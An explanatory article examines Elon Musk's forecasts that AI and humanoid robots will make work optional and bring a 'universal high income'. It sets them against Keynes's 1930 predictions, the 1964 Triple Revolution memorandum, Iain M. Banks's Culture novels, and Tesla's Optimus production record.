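# Elon Musk's prediction that AI will make work optional

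## What Musk predicted, and the terms needed to follow it

Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, predicts that artificial intelligence and robots will make work optional, so people will not have to work for a living. He also predicts that money will stop being relevant and that everyone will have a "universal high income". He has repeated these claims since 2024 at conferences, on podcasts and on X, the social network he owns. In March 2026 the investor Mark Cuban replied with a parody of the risk warnings that companies print when they sell shares to the public.

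Musk made the best-known version of his claim about work at the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum, held at the Kennedy Center in Washington on 19 November 2025. He was answering a question about the long-term effect of AI and robots on the workforce, and Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades* quotes the answer at length. He said he did not know what "long term" meant, "maybe it's 10, 20 years or something like that", but that by then "work will be optional". He compared having a job at that point to playing a sport or a video game, or to growing vegetables in the backyard, which is much harder than buying them in a shop but which some people do because they enjoy it. He added that getting to that point would take "a lot of work".

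On the same panel, Musk guessed that money would stop being relevant "if you go out long enough", provided that AI and robotics keep improving. He gave no number of years. The headline of Rogelberg's *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years* (2026), in the business magazine Fortune, applied the same timeline to optional work and irrelevant money, and many readers will have seen the prediction in that form.

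Musk predicted "universal high income" before he made either remark. At the Viva Technology conference in Paris in May 2024, according to Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*, he said that "in a benign scenario, probably none of us will have a job" and that everyone would have a high income rather than a basic one. He put the chance of this outcome at 80%. In the negative scenario, he said, "all bets are off". The prediction is therefore conditional, though Musk and others tend to leave out the condition when they repeat it in a single line.

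### Musk, Cuban and what Musk's companies sell

Two of Musk's companies sell, or plan to sell, the machines that he predicts will make work optional. Tesla is developing Optimus, a humanoid (a general-purpose robot with a human-like body). SpaceX launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet service. Since merging with xAI, Musk's AI company, it also offers the chatbot Grok, which competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. ABC News' *Elon Musk vows to give a share of SpaceX stock* (2026) put SpaceX's value at nearly $2 trillion in October 2026 and named Musk as the company's largest individual shareholder. SpaceX's first sale of shares to the public, on 12 June 2026, made Musk the world's first trillionaire, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Despite his new trillionaire status*.

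Musk's pay depends on the robots too. Fore (2026) notes in *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future* that Musk's trillion-dollar pay package at Tesla includes a goal of delivering one million humanoid robots, and Rogelberg reports that Musk wants Optimus to account for 80% of Tesla's value. Quartz pointed to this "strong financial interest" in its coverage of the Washington forum. That interest is a good reason to look for evidence beyond Musk's own word, though it doesn't settle whether the forecast is right.

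Cuban made a fortune as a technology investor and became famous on *Shark Tank*, a television programme in which entrepreneurs pitch to investors. He had been thinking about automation for some time before the exchange with Musk. In 2017 he wrote that "we need to prepare" for the jobs that robots and AI would destroy. But he rejected basic income, the remedy that many in his industry favoured, according to Solomon's *Mark Cuban Says Basic Income Would Be the ‘Worst Response’ to Automation* (2017).

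### When Musk said it

Musk made the "10 to 20 years" remark at the forum in Washington on 19 November 2025, but many accounts date it to January 2026. Fortune first ran its story on 20 November and reissued it on 19 January 2026. The reissue adds new material, including a podcast from "earlier this month", but the caption under Musk's photograph still dates the forum to "this week". Anyone who trusts the caption will get the order of events wrong, because the forum came before Musk's remarks in December 2025 and January 2026 that people need not save money.

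The main statements up to autumn 2026 run as follows.

- May 2024: in Paris, Musk gave 80% odds to a future in which people need no jobs and lack for nothing.
- October 2025: he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that anyone could have any product or service "in a benign scenario", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Said Work Will Be 'Optional' In The Coming Years*.
- 19 November 2025: at the Washington forum, he gave optional work a date, 10 or 20 years off.
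- 30 November 2025: on Nikhil Kamath's podcast he shortened that to under 20 years and perhaps 10 or 15, as Coacci (2025) reported in *Forget the four-day workweek, Elon Musk predicts you won’t have to work*.
- 17 December 2025: he told the investor Ray Dalio on X that there would be "no need to save money", a reply covered in Pringle's *Elon Musk says there will be ‘no poverty’ in the future* (2025).
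- January 2026: on Peter Diamandis's podcast he said of saving for retirement, "It won't matter", in a remark that Fortune (2026) quoted.
- Late March 2026: he posted "Working will be optional in the future", and Cuban's parody followed on Saturday 28 March, by the dating in Haider's *Mark Cuban Fires Back At Musk's 'Work Optional' Vision* (2026).
- 16 April 2026: he proposed a universal high income by federal cheque, in a post that *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* reproduces.
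- June 2026: around the SpaceX share sale, he again told Diamandis that money "will stop being relevant", Rogelberg reported.
- September 2026: at a G20 meeting he forecast over a billion humanoid robots within a decade, according to money.ro's *Musk: un miliard de roboți*.
- 26 September 2026: he told the state-owned China Media Group that it was "not clear to me that money will even matter", Fore reported.
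- 29 September 2026: outside the White House he promised an "age of abundance", as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*.
- 19 October 2026: he pledged one SpaceX share to every child in the United States, according to ABC News.

Of these, only the two November statements give a number of years until work becomes optional. Counted from that November, 10 to 20 years means between late 2035 and late 2045.

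### Basic income, high income, post-scarcity and labour share

A universal basic income, or UBI, is a regular cash payment to everyone, without conditions, meant to cover basic needs. Unlike unemployment benefit, it is paid to people whether or not they have a job or are looking for one. The idea is much older than the current AI industry, but AI executives have taken it up. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussing UBI as a possible response if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour.

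Universal high income, or UHI, is Musk's phrase for an income that everyone would receive and that would buy far more than basic needs. He has never given an amount, but he has described what people would have. In an August 2025 post that Pringle quotes, he said everyone would have "the best medical care, food, home, transport and everything else". On Kamath's podcast he went further, saying "if you can think of it, you can have it".

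The definition is about what people can buy, so it could be met through larger payments, lower prices, or both. If the government pays everyone $20,000 a year and prices stay where they are, that is a modest basic income. If every price falls to a tenth of today's level, the same cheque buys what $200,000 buys now. Musk has pointed to both payments and prices at different times. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* explains the idea mainly through prices, with robots producing so much that everyone can afford the good life, while the April 2026 post relies on cheques as well. He has not said how much each would contribute, and the cost to the government depends heavily on the split.

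Post-scarcity is a state in which goods and services are so plentiful that nobody needs to ration them by price. Musk takes his picture of it from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, science fiction about a civilisation with superintelligent machines, no traditional jobs and no money. But he said at the forum that there would still be constraints on "power, electricity and mass", so the abundance he has in mind is very large but not infinite.

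Taken literally, post-scarcity is also hard to reconcile with a universal high income, because if nothing has a price, a high income is worth no more than a low one. The two claims are easier to reconcile as stages, with high incomes coming before money loses its use. Musk's wording in the China Media Group interview suggests this order, since he predicted "effectively universal high income" and then doubted that money would matter at all, but he has not spelled out the sequence.

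The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of capital, which includes buildings, machines, software and company shares. The labour share can fall even as the economy grows. For example, workers might receive 60 of an economy's total income of 100. If machines double the total to 200 while the labour share falls from 60% to 20%, workers receive 40, a third less than before, in an economy twice as rich. If prices are unchanged, people who live on wages are poorer, and whether they can live well depends on whether they own some of the capital or someone gives them part of the income from it.

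### Three meanings of "optional"

The word "optional" can mean at least three things here, and Musk moves between them.

Work can be optional in three senses. Machines can do it, so nobody has to work to produce the goods; people can afford to live without a wage; or people who could go on working decide to stop. In ordinary life, one of these is often true without the others. A typist's work is optional in the first sense if the employer has bought software that does the same job, but the typist may still have rent to pay. A nurse who wins the lottery can afford to leave, even though no machine can do the nursing, and may well decide to stay.

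Musk's vegetable garden comparison combines them. The shop stands for the machines, which can supply the vegetables, and the gardener's pleasure stands for the free choice. The comparison assumes that the shopper can afford the vegetables. Also, nobody pays people for vegetables they grow for themselves. If future jobs are like that, people may remain free to work but be unable to earn anything by it. This would fit with Musk's remark in Paris that "probably none of us will have a job", and his description there of jobs as a kind of hobby.

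The same ambiguity arose in an exchange at the White House. Musk said that with robots and superintelligence, everyone in the world could have better medical care than he has now. Stanciuc writes that a reporter called back, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk replied that jobs "have always changed". He had been talking about what machines could provide, and the reporter about who could pay for it. His reply addressed neither. If anything, it pointed to a third possibility, in which people lose their old jobs and find new ones, and work is no more optional than before.

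The financial meaning of "optional" matters most to the prediction, because a high income for everyone is supposed to let people refuse a job. In this sense, work is optional when people can live well without earning a wage. The prediction can be right whether or not they then choose to work.

### What has to be true

To get from today's machines to that state, four things have to happen.

Machines have to do nearly all the tasks people are now paid to do, in kitchens and on building sites as well as at desks. They also have to be cheap and numerous. A robot that can lay bricks in a demonstration will replace few bricklayers if it costs more to run than they do, or if factories can build only a few thousand a year. Then the lower cost of production has to lead to lower prices, but a company with little competition can keep the saving as profit. Finally, the gains have to reach everyone, including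 people who own no shares and no longer earn a wage, whether through low prices, public payments or some form of ownership.

Each of these can hold or fail separately. Capable machines could stay expensive, or they could become cheap while housing, say, does not. Even if prices fell a long way, a person with no income still couldn't buy anything. The economists Rogelberg interviewed about the forum remarks divided the problem similarly. Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania talked about the cost of robots, and Samuel Solomon of Temple University about whether the prosperity would be inclusive. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia raised a question outside the chain, about how people would form meaningful relationships, many of which they now find at work.

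If each of the four steps had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. For all four together to have the 80% odds that Musk gave in Paris, each step would need a chance of nearly 95%. The steps are not independent, since cheap and plentiful robots would make falling prices more likely, and this raises the combined odds somewhat. But Musk gave the Paris odds without a deadline, while his Washington forecast needs all four steps to be complete by about 2045.

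## Earlier predictions that work would end, 1930 to mid-2025

People predicted long before Musk that machines would free them from work. The best-known forecast is by the British economist John Maynard Keynes, who published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* in 1930, as the Great Depression was setting in. Keynes looked beyond the slump and asked how well people would live in a hundred years. 2030 is four years away, so we can say fairly precisely what he got right.

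### Keynes's 15-hour week

Keynes based his prediction on compound growth. He supposed that the world's stock of capital might grow by 2% a year, which would make it more than seven times as large after a century, and he put the improvement in technical efficiency at more than 1% a year. He predicted that by 2030 the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high as in 1930. He didn't show how the two rates lead to that range, but it requires only moderate growth, 1.4% a year for a fourfold rise over the century and 2.1% for an eightfold rise.

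Keynes distinguished absolute needs, such as food, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only because satisfying them lifts a person above the neighbours. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, but that people could satisfy their absolute needs, perhaps quite soon, and would then prefer to spend their energy on something other than making a living.

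Keynes expected so little necessary work to remain that people would want to share it out, because most of them would be unhappy with none. He thought three hours a day, or a 15-hour week, would be enough "to satisfy the old Adam in most of us". Before then, he expected a temporary phase of what he named "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it.

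Keynes was right about output. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, calculated that American output per head was on course to reach eight times its 1929 level by 2029. Britain grew more slowly, but in *The 15-Hour Week* (2021) the economic historian Nicholas Crafts put its income per head in 2011 at a little over five times the 1931 level. Keynes had assumed no important wars and no important increase in population, but his income forecast held up despite the Second World War and a roughly fourfold increase in the world's population.

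Keynes's forecast for working hours did not come true. The American full-time week had fallen from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930, so he was extending a century-old trend, and it continued for another forty years. By 1970 the average was just under 39 hours. It then stopped falling, and was 39.2 hours in 2007 and 38.5 in 2012, the last year in Friedman's series. In Britain, men's paid work fell from 48 hours a week in 1931 to about 35 in 2011, averaged over the whole year including holidays.

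If British income per head was five times as high in 2011 as in 1931, and the average week was 35 hours, a worker in 2011 could have earned the average 1931 income in about seven hours a week. Keynes's fifteen-hour week would have paid for roughly double the 1931 standard of living, but hardly anyone worked so little.

Crafts partly defends Keynes by counting work over a whole lifetime. Men in 2011 could expect far longer retirements than men in 1931, mainly because they lived longer. A 20-year-old man in 1931 could expect to spend 38.5% of his remaining waking hours in paid work, compared with 22.8% in 2011. Expected hours outside paid work had risen by 58%, which Crafts reckons is more than Keynes would have predicted. Some of that time went on housework, since men did more of it as married women took paid jobs, but leisure alone still rose by around 40%. *The Figure*, from the Swiss think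 tank Avenir Suisse, estimates that a university student aged 20 today will average about 20 hours of work a week over a lifetime, compared with more than 40 for someone born in 1930. People took a good deal of their new wealth as free time, mostly at the end of their lives.

### Why the working week stopped shrinking

One reason is that wants grew along with incomes. Few people in 2011 would have accepted the living standards of 1931, including its housing and medicine, in exchange for a seven-hour week. Keynes knew about relative needs but gave them too little weight. Friedman adds that people get used to a higher income, so the pleasure wears off and it takes a further rise to bring it back. He also points to goods that become necessities once most other people have them. Fewer than half of American households had a telephone in 1930, so a family could manage without one. Today a person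 without any phone is cut off from ordinary life, as is a person without a car in a city laid out for cars.

Musk's prediction will come true only if people can live well without a wage, and their idea of living well will have changed again by 2045.

Friedman's main explanation is that the gains were unequal. Keynes reasoned about the average, and the typical American family did much worse than that. The income of the median family, the one in the middle, grew by 2.8% a year after inflation between 1947 and 1973, but by only 0.3% a year from 1973 to 2012. Hourly pay for workers who don't supervise others rose from $12.27 to $21.23 in the first period, in 2013 dollars, and had slipped to $20.13 by 2013. If median income kept up its average pace since 1947 for a full century, it would reach about three and a half times its starting level, while output per head was on course to reach eight times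 its own. The timing also fits this explanation well, since the working week stopped shrinking in the same decade that median income growth slowed.

Stagnant pay doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, people whose pay rose should have cut their hours. In Britain, highly educated men's pay did rise, but Crafts reports that they spent more time in paid work in 2014 than forty years earlier. They had also overtaken men with little education, at 332 minutes a day against 318. This British evidence doesn't refute Friedman, whose argument is about America.

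The most likely explanation is that free time became more expensive as wages rose. Suppose a lawyer's pay rises from $50 to $100 an hour. She can now afford to work less, which economists call the income effect. But a four-hour afternoon off now costs her $400 in lost earnings instead of $200, which gives her a reason to work more. This is the substitution effect, and economists can't tell from theory alone which effect will be stronger. Keynes in effect assumed that the income effect would be much stronger. Longer retirements also gave people a reason to work more, because they had to save enough beforehand to pay for them.

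Here Musk's forecast has an advantage over Keynes's. The generations Keynes wrote about grew richer mostly through higher wages, which meant they gave up more pay for each hour they took off. A universal high income would reach people whether or not they worked, so it would make them richer without increasing the pay they lost by taking time off. If machines also pushed wages down, they would lose less. The unequal gains are much less encouraging for Musk. Over most of a century, output grew about as fast as an optimist had predicted, but the typical family received far less than its proportional share of the growth.

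The economist James Meade saw this danger in 1965. Friedman recounts that Meade expected automated industries to need few workers, so wages would fall and a growing share of income would go to the owners of the machines. The rest of the population could not afford to turn down jobs as "butlers, footmen, kitchen maids" and the like.

### The "Triple Revolution" memorandum of 1964

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American writers, academics and activists, had already proposed a guaranteed income as a remedy in a March 1964 memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. Its signatories included the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and Bayard Rustin, who had organised the March on Washington the year before. The committee's main concern was the revolution in "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The other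 two revolutions were in nuclear weapons and civil rights.

The committee argued that in an industrial economy people get the right to consume by holding a job. Cybernation, it said, lets machines produce almost without limit while employing fewer and fewer people. Those who lose their jobs can no longer buy much, so firms produce less and lay off more workers. Poverty then persists in a country that could easily end it. The committee concluded that the government should break the link between jobs and incomes and guarantee everyone "an adequate income as a matter of right". For the transition, it also wanted public works, new housing, 100,000 extra teachers a year and a tax system that redistributed more.

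The committee pointed to official unemployment, which had been at or above 5.5% so far in the 1960s, and estimated that more than eight million people wanted work, twice the official count. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year since 1960, faster than its historical average. Of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, the committee attributed only about 200,000 to private industry's own efforts. It thought that once computers reached the service industries, private employers might create no significant number of jobs.

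The White House thanked the committee and mentioned that Johnson had asked Congress for a commission on technological change. The labour market then recovered, and US unemployment averaged less than 4% from 1966 to 1969. The economy had 69 million jobs when the committee wrote, according to its memorandum, and has about 160 million today.

The Vietnam War can't explain sixty years of hiring, much of it in the services where the committee expected computers to replace workers. The committee could have attributed part of the boom to the war, and it had warned that military spending was hiding the real level of unemployment. But it had mistaken a few years of weak demand for a permanent change. The conditional part of its argument still holds. If machines ever make most labour unnecessary, people will need an income from somewhere other than a job. Musk's case for a universal high income rests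 on the same reasoning.

### The Culture, a society without money

Musk's picture of a future in which work is optional comes from fiction. In June 2018 he described himself on Twitter as a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". Carroll quotes the post with some scepticism in *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*. SpaceX has named several of its vessels after sentient ships in Banks's Culture novels. In May 2024 Musk called the series "the best envisioning of a future AI", according to *Elon Musk says AI will take all our jobs* (Kelly, 2024).

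The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks described his invented society, the Culture, in the essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994). Some thirty trillion people live in it, most of them in enormous artificial habitats in space. Factories run themselves, and any human labour is "indistinguishable from play, or a hobby". Nobody uses money because nothing material is scarce. The Culture has a saying that money is a sign of poverty. *POP culture*, a personal web page about the books, explains that a society needs money only while there isn't enough to go round.

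Superintelligent AIs called Minds mostly run this society. Each large ship has a Mind, and the humans aboard are not needed to fly it. Banks describes their status as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Anyone can call a referendum on anything, and everyone affected by the result, human or machine, has one vote. A machine usually carries out the decision, while humans take turns as liaison officers. The arrangement depends on the Minds being benevolent. Banks thought it "quite possible" that real AIs would agree to help the civilisation that made them. Vice remarked on how much this society resembles the AI rule that Musk had warned against.

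Banks also assumes in the novels that nobody owns the machines. He was a socialist, and in the essay he argued that a planned economy could be more productive and morally better than a market if citizens constantly took part in the planning. In his history of the Culture, its founders escaped states and corporations by moving to self-supporting ships and habitats that were hard to control from outside. Their descendants therefore have no shareholders to pay or wages to replace. Musk's robots would belong to companies, at least at first, and Banks doesn't explain in the novels how to get from company ownership to a society without money. It's hard to fault him for this, since his essay opens by reminding readers that the Culture doesn't exist.

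### Musk's forecasts from 2016 to 2025

Musk's first public prediction on the subject was much more modest. In a CNBC interview in November 2016, he said there was "a pretty good chance we end up with a universal basic income", or something similar, because of automation. "I'm not sure what else one would do," he added (Morris, 2016, *Elon Musk Thinks Automation Will Lead to a Universal Basic Income*).

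By February 2017 Musk was more certain. At the World Government Summit in Dubai he said of basic income, "I don't think we're going to have a choice", according to the summit's *Elon Musk warns global governments about the future* (2017). In a longer quotation published by the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN, 2017), he stressed that he was describing what would probably happen, not what he wished for. He expected automation to make almost everything very cheap, but still thought people would need a basic income.

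The job losses he had in mind were also smaller. Newsweek reported that he spoke in Dubai of 12 to 15% of the workforce becoming unemployed within 20 years, mostly because so many people drive for a living. In the same talk he predicted that within ten years it would be unusual for manufacturers to build cars that were not driverless. That deadline falls in early 2027, and most new cars still need a driver. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so the direction of the forecast was reasonable, but the date was much too early. His later dates for optional work therefore deserve some caution.

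Musk introduced the idea of a universal high income on 2 November 2023, in a conversation in London with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. That spring Musk had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and had then founded xAI. He told Sunak that "there will come a point where no job is needed", and that people could still have one for personal satisfaction. *Elon Musk says AI will create a future* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him as saying, "We won't have universal basic income, we'll have universal high income." Earlier, in Dubai, he had spoken of mass unemployment as a problem that governments would have to manage. Now he thought that having AI do most jobs was "probably a good thing", though he said the chance of AI going bad was above zero and compared AI to a genie whose wishes tend to end badly.

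Six months later, at Viva Technology in Paris, Musk gave the benign scenario an 80% chance. He did not explain how he had arrived at that figure. Pringle (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts jobs will become ‘kinda like a hobby’*, notes that Musk did not say when this would happen. Without a date, nobody can ever show the estimate to be wrong. Musk also asked whether life would still have meaning, as he had in Dubai.

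In Riyadh on 13 May 2025, Musk tied the prediction to robots. He said economic output is productivity per person multiplied by the number of people, so humanoid robots that work as people do would remove the limit on the number of workers. He imagined tens of billions of them and a world economy ten times its present size, according to the Saudi Gazette's *Elon Musk lauds Saudi approval for Starlink's use* (2025). He said the result might be a "high universal income" with which "anyone can have whatever goods and services they want". He again warned that people might mismanage the technology.

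Even the top of Keynes's range was an eightfold rise over a century. At 3% a year, roughly the recent growth rate of the world economy, a tenfold increase would take 78 years. A tenfold increase in 20 years, the longer of the two periods Musk would name that November in Washington, would require the world economy to grow by 12% a year. China grew at around 10% a year for three decades, but it was catching up with richer countries and could adopt their technology. If robots can build more robots, past growth rates may be a poor guide. The Riyadh formula covers only what the world could produce. The robots are workers in it, and the income they generate goes first to their owners.

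As the income Musk promised grew, he said less about who would pay for it. In Dubai he mentioned neither an amount nor a tax, but a basic income implies a government that collects taxes and sends out money. With Sunak he described the high income as a kind of "equalizer" because everyone would have access to the technology, but access to an AI model does not give people money for rent. After the Paris talk, Kelly pointed out that Musk had not said what a universal high income would look like, and Sarcina (2024), in *Elon Musk*, pointed out that he had not said how it would be distributed. *Elon Musk in Riyadh* (2025), a summary by the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT), describes him as going "beyond" basic income to an economy of abundance, again with no mention of who would pay.

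In 2017 Musk predicted that almost everything would become very cheap and that governments would have to pay everyone an income. By 2025 he was promising far more but had stopped mentioning the payment, and he did not mention it again until he proposed federal cheques in April 2026. He may have thought that very low prices would make the payment unnecessary, although his 2017 prediction had included both.

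## November 2025: a date for optional work, and the robots it depends on

In Rogelberg's account of Musk's forecast, work becomes optional because millions of robots join the workforce and raise productivity. On the day Musk gave a date for optional work, he told the Washington forum, "There are no useful humanoid robots at this point," according to an informal transcript by Shimabukuro (2025). He called the existing ones gimmicks and said Tesla would probably make the first useful one.

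The date depends on robots because so much work is physical. AI at a computer can draft a contract or write software, but it can't fit a boiler or lift a patient out of bed. Musk made the same distinction at a G20 meeting on 1 September 2026, when he predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would handle nearly all digital tasks, meaning those that don't involve reshaping atoms, according to The Standard's *Elon Musk says AI will add US30 trillion to global economy*. He expected AI to add 20 to 30% to the world economy, or $20 trillion to $30 trillion a year, and said humanoid robots could make the gain ten times larger. On those figures, about nine-tenths of the gain would depend on the robots.

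Factories have used robots for decades, but each kind does a narrow job. An engineer who has automated welding usually needs a different machine to automate the next job along the line. Companies building humanoids are betting that one design, made in very large numbers, can do most of these jobs, because people have already designed stairs, door handles and tools for the human body. If they are wrong, engineers would have to automate physical work one task at a time, which would probably take much longer than 20 years.

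### Robots multiplied by productivity

Musk gave a formula for economic output at Davos in January 2026, in a conversation with Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he said that with a large number of humanoid robots, output is "the average productivity per robot times the number of robots". Unlike his Riyadh formula, this one leaves out people. He predicted that robots would outnumber humans and produce so much that people would run out of things to ask them for. But when Fink asked how success would look in 10 or 20 years, Musk began his answer with "I don't know what's going to happen in 10 years."

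The formula is true by definition, whatever the robots produce, but it doesn't specify how many robots there will be or how productive they will be on average. A million robots that only practise in a test area have an average productivity of zero, so their total output is also zero.

According to the news agency IANS, Musk said at the G20 meeting that there would be "well over a billion humanoid robots" in ten years. He said each could produce five times as much as a human worker, so a billion of them would be "more productive than all humans combined".

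A billion robots, each with five times a worker's output, would equal five billion workers. The International Labour Organization projects 186 million unemployed people in 2026, or 4.9% of the labour force (UN News, 2026). That implies a labour force of about 3.8 billion, of whom 3.6 billion have work. The robots would do the work of nearly 40% more people than now have jobs, and humans and robots together would supply about 2.4 times today's labour.

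The factor of five is less extreme than it sounds, because a robot can work longer hours than a person. A week has 168 hours, so a robot that never stopped would work 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour week, and would need to be only about a fifth faster. A robot that worked 20 hours a day, and spent the rest charging or under repair, would have to be about 40% faster. That speed advantage is ordinary for a machine that stamps out car doors, but would be hard to achieve for a robot that works with fingers.

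The number of robots is the harder part. Tesla publishes no running total, so this estimate uses 20,000 as a round figure for all the humanoids in the world in September 2026. Reaching a billion would require 50,000-fold growth, or between 15 and 16 doublings. Over ten years, that is one doubling about every eight months. The starting figure makes little difference, as the table shows. The last column gives the pace needed to reach a billion by November 2045, the end of the period Musk named in Washington.

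| Humanoids in September 2026 | Doublings needed | Doubling time for a billion by September 2036 | Doubling time for a billion by November 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 17.6 | 7 months | 13 months |
| 20,000 | 15.6 | 8 months | 15 months |
| 100,000 | 13.3 | 9 months | 17 months |

Early doublings are easy, because a factory that makes 50 robots a week can soon make 100, but the last ones require enormous output. With a doubling every eight months, the world would have to build about 660 million humanoids in the final year. Tesla delivered 486,500 cars in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of just under two million a year, so the world would have to build about 340 times as many robots in that final year as Tesla now delivers cars. The slower pace in the last column is much easier to believe, and it would still put a billion robots in the world within 20 years of the forum. Musk's September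 forecast is therefore much bolder than his November one, at least at the far end of the range.

At an earlier conference in Riyadh, Musk made an even higher forecast of 10 billion humanoids by 2040, according to the Bangkok Post. To get from one billion in 2036 to 10 billion in 2040, the number of robots would have to double about every 14 months.

### Where Optimus stands in December 2026

Tesla announced its robot in 2021 and said it would do "unsafe, repetitive or boring tasks". *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Tesla made a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 and several hundred a week in August. Managers reportedly wanted a line that could make more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year.

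The line is in Fremont, California, where Tesla used to build its Model S and Model X cars. In October the company announced that the line had produced the first robots to meet its standard for mass production. But *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) points out that Tesla's third-quarter report gives no output, orders or revenue for Optimus and leaves the entry for its production capacity blank. If Tesla has built 300 to 500 robots a week since the start of August, that makes about 5,000 to 9,000 by early December, plus a smaller number built before August.

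Few of these robots do paid work. Tesla uses most of them for testing, training and collecting data, according to the September report. It programs the ones in its factories for specific tasks and keeps them under supervision in tightly controlled areas. Tesla intends to sell a different version, which still has to pass stricter durability tests.

The date for outside customers has moved repeatedly, as have the production targets.

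- In 2022 Musk said people could probably buy an Optimus "within three to five years", as Fortune (2025) recalled. The five years run out in 2027, and nobody outside Tesla has one yet.
- He later planned "low production" for Tesla's own factories by 2025 and "high production", for other companies too, "hopefully" in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Tesla was still testing in small batches in the spring of 2026.
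- Tesla's targets were 5,000 robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026. Musk reportedly gave up the first because of problems with the design of the hand, Longport wrote. The second is out of reach, because even 1,000 a week from August onwards would have produced only about 22,000.
- Tesla meant to unveil the third version, V3, in the first quarter of 2026. It is now eight months late, and Musk gave no new date at the shareholder meeting in December, according to 中财网's *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (2026).
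- At Davos in January 2026 he expected Optimus to move from simple factory tasks to more complex ones by the end of the year, and Tesla to sell robots to the public by the end of 2027.
- In October he said that deliveries to other companies would begin around the end of 2027, starting with industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. Buyers should not expect large sales in 2027, 易 reports.

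At the annual meeting on 3 December, Musk kept to that schedule and said Tesla should be making a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

This pattern of delay matters to a forecast built on doublings. If the first useful robots arrive two years late and the stock still has to reach a billion by September 2036, it will have to double about every six months instead of every eight. The record doesn't show that the robots will never work. Tesla went from a few dozen a week to several hundred within months, and an engineer might call a delay of two or three years normal for a machine this complicated.

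Tesla has designed the Fremont line to build a million robots a year. Musk said in October that reaching that rate would take at least another year, because parts of the design keep changing. A second line in Texas is supposed to eventually build 10 million a year, and at that rate a billion robots would take a century.

Parts are another difficulty. Each robot needs 14 harmonic reducers, compact gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. A million robots would need 14 million, about six times what the world makes now, according to 克雷西 (2026), in *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！马斯克：全球没对手*. Current output would supply about 170,000 robots a year, if no other industry used any. For 660 million robots, production would have to rise about 4,000-fold, unless engineers find a design that needs fewer reducers. Musk told shareholders that mass production is 10 to 100 times as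 hard as designing a prototype.

Other companies are also building humanoid robots, and Musk's forecast doesn't require Tesla to beat them. Musk says no other company is close to making humanoids at scale, but Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, considers the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Hyundai-owned Boston Dynamics at least as far along as Tesla. He adds that they face the same problems with hands, durability and AI. More manufacturers would mean more factories and might solve these problems sooner, but a shortage of gears would hold back all of them.

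### Hands

On the October earnings call, Musk agreed with one of his engineers that the hand was the main problem. Fingers have to be soft enough to hold something delicate and tough enough to survive constant wear, and a robot's skin does not heal like a person's. The hand also needs custom gears, which are not yet reliable. One of the unsolved problems Musk listed was keeping the robot from wearing out after a month of use.

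The cost of a robot's labour depends heavily on how long the robot lasts. Musk has said that Optimus should cost less than $20,000. At $20,000, a robot that worked 20 hours a day for three years would cost about 91 cents per hour of work, before electricity and repairs. If it wore out after a month, it would cost about $33 an hour, more than most people in the world earn. A ten-minute demonstration doesn't show how long a robot will last.

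Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that better gears would be enough. In a September 2025 essay, he wrote that "today's humanoid robots will not learn how to be dexterous", no matter how much investors spend on training them.

He argues that a robot that learns mainly by watching people lacks the information it most needs for delicate work, which comes from touch. A person who takes an egg out of a carton feels it begin to slip and tightens their grip before thinking about it. A video of this shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Language models learned from an immense stock of text that people had already written, but nobody has a comparable stock of recorded touch.

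More than a year later, the evidence on Optimus mostly supports Brooks. The robot's hands are fragile, and it can't yet handle a general range of tasks. Tesla also lacks the data it needs. It collects driving data from millions of owners' cars, but it has no comparable fleet of robots working in kitchens and warehouses.

The best reply to Brooks is that robots can collect the missing data themselves. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them to practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. They will learn from demonstrations and video, and by reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries something many times and the training rewards the attempts that succeed. As they practise, the robots can record force as well as images if their hands have good enough sensors. This could work, and Tesla could then send a skill that one robot learns to all the others as a software update, but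 so far it is mostly a plan. In October Musk promised that a video of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed would come within a month or two, and he remarked that many other companies' demonstrations are scripted. A robot that handled unfamiliar objects through a year of factory shifts would be much stronger evidence against Brooks than any video.

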